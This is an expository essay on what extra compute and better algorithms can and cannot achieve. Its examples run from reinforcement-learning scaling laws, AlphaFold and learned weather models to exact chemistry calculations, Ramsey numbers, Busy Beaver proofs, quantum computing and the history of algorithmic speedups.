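In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Companies also use more compute when the model answers a question, by letting it write out a long chain of reasoning first or by running several attempts in parallel.

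Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time to find a scaling law for reinforcement learning. The share of problems that a model solves can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Cmid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

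The ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic for the model's last calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. If the fitted curves are right, the less precise version could not have reached 61% with any amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that look better in small experiments do worse in large ones.

AI companies report steady gains from this kind of training. Microsoft AI (2026) describes performance that rises with the logarithm of the amount of training over thousands of steps, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same pattern. This trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but it could be the middle of an S-shaped curve, so performance may still level off with more training.

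Some of the gain is more reliable use of known strategies. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training on mathematics problems. The trained models more often solved a problem on the first try, but the original versions often solved more problems when each model had 1,024 tries. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate of one of the models from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues also found that fitted curves predict later progress better for some abilities than for others.

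The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of compute. His evidence comes from charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. Letting the model use 100 times more compute to answer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning only raised the score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord points out that the early increases added little to total training compute because companies started with almost no reinforcement learning. Once it takes up half of the training compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

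Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that a few charts without numbers on their axes are weak evidence, and that better training methods can more than double the slope. It also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten a year. For example, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025, and another needed about 5 million that December. Ord expected only another jump or two from cheap reinforcement learning after mid-2025. Models have improved greatly since then, but the companies haven't published enough to show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

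### AlphaFold and the simulation of folding

Machine learning can also replace calculations that scientists already know how to do. For example, the direct way to compute the shape a protein folds into is to simulate the motion of every atom. The program calculates the forces on the atoms, moves them slightly, and repeats. Each step covers about 2.5 millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a thousandth of a second takes 400 billion steps. The steps have to run one after another, which limits how much extra processors help.

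D. E. Shaw Research built a supercomputer called Anton for this purpose. Anton simulated roughly 10 to 20 millionths of a second per day, so simulating a thousandth of a second took months. In 2011 the company's researchers reported that they had folded twelve small proteins this way, with results close to the measured shapes. The proteins had 10 to 80 amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and the researchers chose them because they fold unusually fast. Many proteins have several hundred amino acids and take far longer to fold.

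DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. It learned how a protein's sequence of amino acids relates to its shape from about 170,000 measured structures. It also compares the sequence with those of related proteins, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. At the CASP contest in 2020, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was about three times as large. For a protein of 384 amino acids, the network takes about a minute on a single graphics chip, plus the time to find related sequences.

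AlphaFold 2 needed surprisingly little compute. DeepMind trained it for about eleven days on 128 processor cores, which could perform fewer than 10^22 operations in that time at full speed. Japan's K computer, the fastest supercomputer of 2011, could have done that many in under ten days. This count excludes the many experiments DeepMind ran to find the design. In the contest's hardest category, AlphaFold 2 scored 87, compared with just under 60 for its predecessor two years earlier. At Rosetta's rate of about 0.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same improvement would have needed about ninety tenfold increases. Machine learning made this progress possible, but a lack of computing power had not been the obstacle.

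The data cost far more than the training. The US partner in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these structures, assumes that measuring a structure again would cost about $100,000 on average. At that rate, 170,000 structures would cost $17 billion, whereas DeepMind's final training run would have cost some tens of thousands of dollars at cloud prices. AlphaFold 2 also becomes much less accurate when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives. It predicts only the final shape, so scientists still need simulations to study how a protein folds or moves.

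DeepMind built a good deal of human design into AlphaFold 2, including knowledge of geometry. It removed much of this from AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, and let the network learn more from data, in line with Sutton's advice.

### Learned weather models

Weather forecasting is a harder test for machine learning because it already had physical models that worked and kept improving. DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of weather records, using 32 chips for about four weeks. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, whereas a physical model needs a supercomputer. In DeepMind's tests, GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's main physical forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

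Weather services now use such models every day. ECMWF began running its own learned model alongside its physical one in February 2025. It reports that the learned model outperforms the physical one by up to 20% on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model based on GraphCast that uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physical model. The first version predicted the paths of tropical storms more accurately than the physical model but their strength less accurately.

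A thousandfold saving would equal about 15 years of hardware progress at the Moore's law pace. But such a saving relies heavily on earlier physical modeling. The weather records come from ERA5, a data set that ECMWF made by running a physical model over past decades and correcting it with observations. The model estimates the weather at places and times where nobody took measurements. Its output has a grid spacing of about 30 km, so a program trained only on ERA5 can't learn the details of a single thunderstorm.

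Learned models are also less reliable for weather unlike any in their training data. When Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained a model called FourCastNet on data with all strong tropical cyclones removed, it badly underestimated the strongest storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model did better in that region than when they removed them everywhere, because it could learn from storms elsewhere. Another group found in 2025 that ECMWF's physical model still beat the leading learned models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

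Most learned weather models also need a physical model for every forecast, because they start from an estimate of the current weather that combines new observations with an earlier forecast from a physical model. ECMWF is experimenting with a model that learns from observations alone and starts its forecasts directly from them.

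## Problems whose cost grows exponentially or faster

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. Coveney and Highfield, who quote him, point out that chemists still can't convincingly predict the boiling point of water from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen atoms. Chemistry passes McCarthy's test, since an exact program exists and works on small molecules. But the computation required grows so fast with the number of electrons that passing the test doesn't mean faster machines will help much.

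### Counting arrangements of electrons

The exact method, called full configuration interaction, starts from a fixed set of orbitals. Each orbital has room for two electrons, one with spin up and one with spin down. The program considers every way of arranging the electrons among the orbitals and calculates how much each arrangement contributes to the true state of the molecule. With N orbitals, a electrons with spin up and b with spin down, the number of arrangements is

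C(N, a) × C(N, b),

where C(N, a) is the number of ways to choose a things from N.

Twenty electrons in 20 orbitals, half of them with each spin, can be arranged in 184,756 × 184,756, or about 3.4 × 10^10, ways. The number rises to 5 × 10^11 for 22 electrons in 22 orbitals and 7.3 × 10^12 for 24 in 24, so adding two electrons and two orbitals multiplies it by about 15. If the work rises in proportion, hardware would take nearly six years to make up for each such addition at the Moore's law pace, and more than 15 years at the recent pace of the fastest supercomputers.

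Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* that the largest exact calculations grew from billions of electron arrangements in 1990 to trillions in 2024, which they attribute mainly to better hardware. A thousandfold increase in arrangements allows for only about five more electrons in five more orbitals. Memory limited the calculations as much as speed did, because the programs stored a number for every arrangement.

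Shayit and colleagues then gained another factor of a thousand, mostly through a better method. They calculated the lowest energy of a magnesium atom, with 12 electrons and 1.05 × 10^15 arrangements. They divided the orbitals into 12 small groups and sorted the arrangements by how many electrons each group contained. This let the program reuse short lists of the possible moves within each group and skip categories of arrangements that contributed nothing. The program also dropped very small numbers, which left an error of at most seven millionths of a hartree, the unit of energy that chemists use. Storing everything would have taken 112 petabytes, or the memory of 218,000 of the supercomputer's nodes. The compressed version took 457 terabytes and ran on 1,500 nodes in 8.6 hours.

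Even this result is exact only for the chosen orbitals, and a real atom has infinitely many.

Walter Kohn, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, called this kind of growth an "exponential wall" in his Nobel lecture. Suppose a table uses only three values for each of an electron's three coordinates. A hundred electrons have 300 coordinates, so a table covering every combination would have 3^300 entries, or about 10^143.

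### Ways around the wall

Kohn himself avoided the problem with density functional theory. In 1964 he and Pierre Hohenberg proved that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. The density is a function of three coordinates, no matter how many electrons there are. In the usual version of the theory, which Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham published a year later, the amount of computation grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons. Chemists routinely use the method for molecules with hundreds of atoms.

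Nobody has a usable exact formula for calculating the energy from the density, so chemists use approximate ones, which fail in some well-known cases. The standard approximations are inaccurate when a chemical bond stretches and breaks. They also predict that cobalt oxide conducts electricity like a metal, though it is an insulator. A faster computer doesn't correct these errors, because the program already solves the approximate equations accurately.

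In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that a fast way to compute the exact formula would also solve problems that are thought to be hard even for quantum computers. Computing the formula exactly is therefore still thought to take exponential time, and chemists approximate it instead.

Another approach keeps the exact method's equations but uses only the arrangements that matter most. The program starts with a few arrangements, repeatedly adds the ones that would change the energy most, and stops when the energy settles. *Go Green* (Loos, Damour and colleagues, 2024) tested this on propane, for which another group had just done the exact calculation with 1.3 trillion arrangements. The result was within about a millionth of a hartree of the exact energy, a thousandth of the error chemists usually accept, and took a fraction of the computation.

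This lets programs handle much bigger molecules. In 2020 several groups used this and other approximations to calculate the energy of benzene, with 30 electrons in 108 orbitals. That is nearly 10^36 arrangements, and hardware growth alone, at the Moore's law pace, would take about a century to get there from the magnesium record. Most of the approximate methods gave nearly the same energy. But selecting arrangements works best when a few of them dominate. In some molecules with several metal atoms, including parts of important enzymes, a great many arrangements contribute about equally, and the number the program has to keep also grows exponentially.

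### The sign problem

Physicists can also sample arrangements at random instead of listing them all, as they do in lattice QCD. These quantum Monte Carlo methods work well when every arrangement contributes positively. Electrons are harder to handle because swapping two of them reverses the sign of the wave function, the mathematical description of their state. Some contributions are then positive and others negative, and the answer is a small difference between two large sums.

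Let s be the average sign of the contributions. It is 1 if they are all positive and close to 0 if they nearly cancel. After M samples, the random error in this average is about 1/√M, so the program needs more than 1/s² samples to distinguish the average from zero. In many systems, s shrinks exponentially as the number of particles grows. If every ten additional particles halve s, 100 particles need about a million samples and 200 particles need about a trillion.

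Matthias Troyer and Uwe-Jens Wiese showed in 2005 that a general solution to the sign problem is "almost certainly unattainable". In *Computational complexity and fundamental limitations to fermionic quantum Monte Carlo simulations*, they started with a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms pull each other in conflicting directions. Finding its lowest-energy state is NP-hard. They rewrote that search as a quantum simulation with a sign problem, so a general solution would also solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

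The proof rules out a general solution to the sign problem (unless P = NP), but a physicist usually studies one material. *Sign Problem in Quantum Monte Carlo Simulation* (2022) describes many models of electrons in crystals that have no sign problem or only a mild one, often because a symmetry makes the negative signs cancel. However, *On the Fermion Sign Problem in Imaginary-Time Projection Continuum Quantum Monte Carlo* (2016) points out that there is no known test for determining in advance whether a given system is one of the hard ones.

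*Electronic structure quantum Monte Carlo* (2010) suggests the more practical goal of finding the method whose computing requirements grow most slowly for a given error, such as 0.1 or 0.01 electronvolts. This is sensible when researchers can tell how large the error is. In some of the most interesting materials, such as high-temperature superconductors, competing states have almost the same energy, so a small error can make the wrong state appear to have the lowest energy.

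### Ramsey numbers

Chemists can often work with an approximate energy, but mathematicians looking for a whole number need the exact value. *Study of Exoo's Lower Bound for Ramsey number R(5,5)* (Ge, Jayasooriya and colleagues, 2022) begins with a well-known puzzle. Any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers, but a group of five may contain neither. The Ramsey number R(5,5) is the smallest group size that guarantees five people who all know each other or five who are all strangers.

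Mathematicians draw the people as points and join every pair with a line, red for acquaintances and blue for strangers. To find R(5,5) by brute force, a computer would check every colouring of the lines for five points joined entirely in one colour. With 43 points there are 903 lines and 2^903 colourings, or about 10^272. A 44th point adds 43 lines, which multiplies the number of colourings by 2^43, or nearly nine trillion.

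At one operation per colouring, LineShine could go through all the colourings of 13 points in a year. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could have performed about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, which would be enough for 28 points. He based the estimate on the universe's total energy, because the laws of physics limit how many operations a given amount of energy can perform per second.

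R(5,5) is at least 43 and at most 46, and finding these bounds took surprisingly little computation. Geoffrey Exoo established the lower bound in 1989 by colouring the lines between 42 points with two colours so that no five points were joined only by lines of one colour. Such a colouring is easy to check because 42 points contain only 850,668 groups of five.

The upper bound is much harder, because it requires a proof that no colouring of 46 points avoids a one-coloured group of five. In *R(5,5) ≤ 46*, Angeltveit and McKay (2024) began by assuming that such a colouring exists. Among the points joined to any given point by red lines, no four can be joined entirely in red, because adding the given point would make a red group of five. Nor can any five be joined entirely in blue. McKay and Stanisław Radziszowski had proved in 1995 that 25 points always contain either a red group of four or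 a blue group of five, so each point has at most 24 red lines. For the same reason, it has at most 24 blue lines. Since each point has 45 lines, between 21 and 24 of them are red.

A colouring of 46 points would therefore consist of overlapping smaller colourings, each with 21 to 24 points. There are 352,366 suitable colourings with 24 points, which a computer can easily handle, but hundreds of quadrillions with 21. Angeltveit and McKay used linear programming, a technique for optimizing under many simple constraints, to show that they only had to consider colourings with unusually many red lines, which left about 376,000. Their programs then tried to join pairs of these into a larger colouring, and every attempt failed.

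The calculation took Angeltveit about 30 years of processor time. McKay repeated it with separate programs, mostly using different methods, which took another 50 years. At a few billion operations a second, the two runs total fewer than 10^19 operations, which LineShine could do in a few seconds at its Linpack speed. Checking every colouring of 46 points would have taken more than 10^311 operations.

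Most experts think that R(5,5) is 43. *R(5,5) ≤ 48* (Angeltveit and McKay, 2017) reports that extensive computer searches have found 656 suitable colourings of 42 points but none of 43. Proving that R(5,5) is 43 will be harder than proving the bound of 46, because a colouring with fewer points can be made of smaller pieces, and there are vastly more of these smaller pieces.

AI has recently helped with the easier side of such problems, proving lower bounds. For *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote and ran searches that raised the lower bounds for R(6,8) and R(8,10). It used at most 76 processor cores at a time, and it found one record colouring less than two hours after it was first asked to improve a bound. Lower bounds are easier because a program can guess one colouring and check it, while an upper bound needs an argument that covers every colouring.

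### Games solved outright

Solving a game means proving how it ends if neither player makes a mistake. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta solved checkers in 2007, after almost two decades of work, proving that it ends in a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but the proof took only about 10^14 calculations. The researchers also built tables of the outcomes of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, so the search could stop as soon as it reached one of them.

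Such a proof can skip most positions. To show that Black can always get at least a draw, the program needs to find only one good move for Black in each position, but it must consider every reply by White. If each player has ten moves to choose from, there are 10^20 possible games of 20 turns, but the proof may need to follow only 10^10 of them. This doubles the number of turns that a program can search with a given amount of compute, though the work still grows exponentially with the number of turns.

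In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa solved Othello, which has about 10^28 positions and also ends in a draw with perfect play. Chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 positions, by John Tromp's estimate. The number of calculations in the checkers proof was roughly the number of positions raised to the two-thirds power. If the same held for chess, the proof would take about 10^30 calculations, and LineShine would need more than ten million years at a thousand operations per calculation. This is only a crude guess. Twenty-four doublings of speed would cut the time to about a year, and at the Moore's law pace those doublings would take 36 years. Because chess has a fixed size, exponential growth in hardware could eventually make it solvable.

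Storage may be the bigger obstacle. Chess programmers have tables for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, but a game starts with 32. In one widely used format, the six-piece tables take about 150 gigabytes and the seven-piece ones about 17 terabytes, over a hundred times as much.

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that every method of solving chess on an n × n board, where n can grow, takes exponential time. Their version leaves out the rule that ends long games in a draw. This is at least a question that people might ask, unlike the artificial problem in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem. But playing chess well doesn't require solving it. Stockfish plays far better than any human without determining whether the opening position is a win or a draw.

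### Busy Beaver numbers

A computer with unlimited time could find any Ramsey number or solve any board game, but no computer could work out every Busy Beaver number, so the sequence is uncomputable in the strict sense.

The definition of the Busy Beaver numbers uses Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that Turing described in 1936. Each machine moves along an endless tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s. It has n states, and its rules use its current state and the symbol it reads to determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A rule can also make it stop. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that starts on a tape of 0s and eventually stops.

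Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether an n-state machine ever stops by running it for S(n) steps. If it was still running after that, it would never stop. Turing proved that no program can do this for every machine, so no program can compute S(n) for every n. The same reasoning shows that S(n) outgrows every computable function. If some computable function were always at least as large as S(n), a program could use it as the time limit instead.

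The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. It took until 2024 to prove that no five-state machine runs longer and then stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which came from an online project with hundreds of participants, most of them without a university post.

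There are 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many are copies of each other or differ only in rules that they never use. Excluding these duplicates left 181,385,789 to examine. Running each of them for 47,176,870 steps takes fewer than 10^16 steps in all, which LineShine could complete in a tiny fraction of a second at one operation per step. But this only identifies the machines that are still running, and the proof has to show that none of them will ever stop.

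The volunteers wrote programs, called deciders, that could prove that large families of machines run forever. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, where the machine doesn't stop in any of them and every step leads to another situation in the set. A machine with such a set runs forever. All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it starts to repeat itself, so nobody could have discovered the pattern by running it step by step. A contributor known as mxdys combined the work into a proof, which the program Coq checked from beginning to end.

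Experts were too pessimistic about the busy beaver problem. Tibor Radó, who invented it, called even the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963. Allen Brady, who later solved that case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five states.

The sixth is a different matter. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that the lower bound from 2022 was already so large that writing it out would take more digits than there are atoms in the universe. In June 2025 mxdys found a machine that runs for more than a tower of eleven million 10s, meaning 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on, and soon afterwards another that runs far longer still. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the current bound as

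S(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1,

where 10↑↑n is a tower of n tens. In this bound, the height of the tower is itself a tower, whose height is a third tower. Researchers can prove that such machines stop because they find rules that skip enormous numbers of steps at once.

As of 30 October 2026, 1,303 six-state machines remained undecided on mxdys's list, or 608 if equivalent machines count once. One particularly hard machine, Antihydra, starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, the machine will almost certainly never stop. But nobody has proved that it runs forever, and a faster computer can only calculate more of the sequence.

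The number of solved six-state Turing machines jumped in September 2026, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of the increase to AI solvers.

Some larger machines encode famous problems. According to Blanchard and colleagues, one 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and one 744-state machine stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, they can't be used to prove that the machine never finds one. Working out S(748) would therefore require new axioms, which no amount of computing power can supply.

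### Do such limits put a ceiling on AI?

Some writers have argued that, because of problems like these, AI can never become much more capable than people. The independent writer Gwern Branwen examines their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Roughly, they argue that most tasks that need intelligence are computationally hard, so even the best AI can only solve slightly larger versions of them than people can. In their view, solving these larger versions brings only slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run.

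One argument Gwern disputes comes from the author Ramez Naam, who used the steep computing requirements of computational chemistry as a model for designing AI. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes N^2 units of work, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could only design one 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that this conclusion can't be right because the AI could copy itself. He also objects to the assumption that the AI's computing budget stays fixed.

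Gwern also disputes a claim by Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". Myhrvold mentions chess and Go as games that computers have mastered. Gwern points out that these games are hard in exactly the sense Myhrvold means, but programs beat all human players at them.

Gwern's best point is that the theorems are about exact answers to the worst cases, which few tasks require. The benzene calculations and Stockfish both support this. He also mentions a tour of 1,904,711 of the world's cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible route, although the problem is NP-hard. Even for R(5,5) and the fifth Busy Beaver number, which do require exact answers, mathematical arguments made it unnecessary to check every case. And if a problem is too hard for computers, it is presumably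 too hard for people too. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof" between humans and machines.

He also argues that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016 the best chess program was rated 476 Elo points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, which gives it an expected score of 94% in a single game. Ignoring draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

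Thousands or millions of times more computing power can overcome steep growth in many polynomial-time problems, as Gwern says, but his argument is less convincing for exponential ones. If a problem takes 2^n steps, a millionfold increase adds only 20 to n, even for an AI. An AI can't always use an approximation instead, because it has to know that the error is small enough. For a material with a severe sign problem, the only way to check may be to make the material and measure it.

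The argument for a ceiling on AI therefore fails, but the complexity limits are real. They refute the strongest claim about compute, if that claim is that hardware alone will make exact answers available. How far an AI can get depends on how often problems have structure it can exploit, and complexity theory gives little guidance about that. Gwern writes that anyone who wants to set a limit on AI would need a much more detailed analysis of how extra compute improves performance on real tasks and what those improvements lead to.

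### What quantum computers would change

Quantum computers would help most with simulating electrons. Their basic units, qubits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. To represent the state of 24 electrons in 24 orbitals, an ordinary computer stores 7.3 trillion numbers, whereas a quantum computer needs 48 qubits, one for each place an electron can occupy. It can also simulate the electrons' motion in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Finding their lowest energy is harder, because the usual method needs a starting guess reasonably close to the true state. Most researchers doubt that any fast method will work for every molecule. Current quantum computers are also error-prone. *Toward chemically accurate quantum simulations on quantum hardware* (2026) describes a way to combine them with supercomputers.

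Coveney and Highfield note that a 1,000-qubit machine could in theory perform more calculations at once than there are particles in the known universe, but they warn against too much excitement. Measuring 1,000 qubits yields only 1,000 bits. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out before measurement, and researchers know how to do this efficiently only for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers.

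Lov Grover's algorithm of 1996 is the best quantum method for searching through possibilities with no structure to exploit, and it takes about the square root of the usual number of steps. Searching every colouring of 43 points this way would still take about 10^136 steps, more than Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe. The Busy Beaver numbers would stay uncomputable even with a quantum computer, because an ordinary computer can do everything a quantum computer can, given enough time.

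## Better algorithms and approximation in classical computing

Angeltveit and McKay proved their bound on R(5,5) with a tiny fraction of the work that brute force would have taken. A few exceptional cases like this don't show how much improved algorithms usually help. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote, using evidence only from linear programming, that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had.

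Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, assembled a much broader sample. They took the problems that 57 textbooks treat as important, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network, and traced each one's history through more than 1,137 research papers. This gave them 113 problems, with about eight algorithms each. They considered only algorithms that give exact answers. A new algorithm counted as an improvement if its worst-case number of operations grew more slowly with problem size.

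Suppose a shopkeeper has a list of daily profits and losses and wants to find the run of consecutive days with the highest total. The obvious method adds up every possible run, which takes about n^3 operations for n days. Ulf Grenander, who posed the problem in 1977, soon reduced this to n^2, and by 1982 another researcher, Kadane, had found a method that needed only n. It goes through the list once, keeping a running total and resetting it to zero whenever it turns negative. For a list of a million days, these improvements cut the number of operations by a factor of a trillion in about five years, a gain that would take hardware 60 years at the Moore's law pace.

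Sherry and Thompson turned such gains into average yearly rates and compared them with the growth in processor speed between 1978 and 2017.

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Problems that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the problems improved little or not at all, even at large sizes, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year because researchers replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. One such problem is finding the order of multiplying a chain of matrices (tables of numbers) that takes the fewest operations. A chain of 100 matrices can be multiplied in about 2 × 10^56 orders. But the best order for a long chain combines the best orders for two shorter ones, so a program can solve each shorter chain once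 and reuse the answer. This takes about n^3 operations for n matrices, or a million for 100.

These figures leave out constant factors, which could cancel the gains. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the constants for 65% of the problems and found that they made almost no difference. Matrix multiplication is a known exception because the algorithms with the best growth rates have constants so large that nobody uses them.

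The percentages also weight every problem equally, however many people depend on it, so they measure how often algorithms improve, not how much of the world's computing those improvements have sped up.

### Why better methods gain more on larger problems

The advantage of a method with a lower exponent grows with the size of the problem. Poisson's equation, which physicists use to calculate the electric field around a set of charges or the gravity of a cloud of gas, is an example. On a grid of n × n × n cells, it becomes a system of n^3 linear equations, each linking the value in one cell to the values in its six neighbours.

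The method taught in school for such systems is elimination, which solves one equation for one unknown, substitutes the result into the others, and repeats. If the program numbers the cells layer by layer, a cell and its neighbour in the next layer are n^2 places apart. Eliminating one unknown can therefore change about n^2 equations with about n^2 unknowns each, which takes about n^4 operations. There are n^3 unknowns, so the total is about n^7 operations.

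Multigrid starts from a guess and improves it. Adjusting each cell to fit its neighbours quickly removes errors that vary sharply from cell to cell. Broad, smooth errors take many more rounds, because each round carries information only one cell further. The program transfers the remaining error to a grid with cells twice as wide, where the same error looks sharper, and continues on coarser and coarser grids. Each grid has an eighth as many cells as the one before, so all the grids together have only 8/7 as many cells as the finest, and the total work is proportional to n^3. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because writing down the answer takes n^3 operations.

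Multigrid thus needs less work than elimination by a factor of about n^4.

| n | Elimination (n^7) | Multigrid (n^3) | Gain | Time for hardware to match it at the Moore's law pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 268 million | 4,096 | 66,000 times | 24 years |
| 64 | 4.4 trillion | 262,144 | 17 million times | 36 years |
| 256 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 17 million | 4.3 billion times | 48 years |
| 1,024 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 trillion times | 60 years |

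Rüde, Willcox and colleagues (2017), in *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering*, use the case of n = 64 to argue that algorithms have kept up with hardware. Their comparison runs from a 1947 paper by John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine to a 1974 paper by Achi Brandt. The result depends on the starting point, though, because by 1950 another method had already reduced the work to about n^4 log n. Measured in doublings, well over half of the gain came in those first three years.

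Multigrid also makes new hardware more useful. Suppose a laboratory buys a machine with eight times the processors and memory, and uses it to double n. With elimination, the work rises 128-fold, so the calculation takes 16 times as long as before, while with multigrid it takes no longer. Rüde and colleagues conclude that large parallel computers need algorithms whose work grows almost in proportion to the size of the problem.

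Poisson's equation suits multigrid unusually well. Basic multigrid can lose its advantage when, for example, the material varies from place to place, and the gain is smaller when the old method was already good. Researchers working with Disney's animation studio used a relative of multigrid to simulate a character's clothing with 371,000 grid points, and the simulation ran six to eight times faster than with existing techniques.

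### How many algorithms are already optimal

The share of textbook problems with a new, better algorithm peaked at about a third in the 1970s and fell to 7% in the 2010s. In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) searched for proofs of the minimum number of operations each problem requires, to find out whether researchers were running out of possible improvements.

To sort a list of n names, a program has to determine which of n! possible orders the list is in. Comparing two names has only two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the remaining orders. The program therefore needs at least log2(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million for a million names. Merge sort, which sorts small parts of the list and then combines them, never needs more than 19 million. No method based on comparing names can improve on merge sort's worst case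 by more than about 2.5%.

Liu found that 64% of the 113 problems have an optimal algorithm, one whose growth rate matches the proven minimum. Another 15% come close. But Liu counts NP-hard problems as optimal once they have an exponential algorithm, and those algorithms may still have a lot of room for improvement. Going from 2^n operations to 1.5^n would make the solvable size 71% larger. An optimal polynomial algorithm exists for 50 of the 113 problems, which is closer to the "around half" in Li and colleagues' summary of this work.

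About 15% of the minimum operation counts depend on unproven conjectures. For example, biologists compare DNA sequences with a method from 1968 that takes n^2 operations for sequences of length n. In 2015 two groups showed that no exact method can be much faster if a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP is true.

Even when an algorithm's growth rate is optimal, programmers can still reduce its constants, run it in parallel, accept approximate answers or use methods that work well on typical cases. Since Liu's count, AI systems have begun to find faster algorithms for classic problems. Memory use has improved even less often than speed. Li and colleagues report that a related survey, *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025), found minimal progress in memory use for 80% of the problems.

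### Linear and integer programming

Worst-case growth rates can be a poor guide to progress in practice. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the most profitable mix of fuels a refinery can make from its crude oil, under limits that can be written as simple sums. Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* traces its modern history to George Dantzig's work in 1947. Dantzig's simplex method moves from one corner of the set of allowed plans to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. In the worst case, the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

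In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different approach, the ellipsoid method, needs only polynomial time. This was a transformation by Sherry and Thompson's measure. But according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no version of the ellipsoid method has performed satisfactorily in practice, while a variant of the simplex method, which has no polynomial-time guarantee, has produced "astonishing" results.

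To measure practical progress, researchers run old and new software on the same problems. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading programs, CPLEX and Gurobi, estimated that by the early 2000s linear programming had become about a million times faster. He attributed a factor of a thousand to machines and another thousand to algorithms. A problem that would once have taken a year then took half a minute. In an example from Gurobi's slides (2017), the 1997 version of CPLEX solved a production planning problem with 1.6 million variables in 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version solved it in 59 seconds. That is a speedup of about 90 times in six years, compared with 16 times for computers improving at the Moore's law pace.

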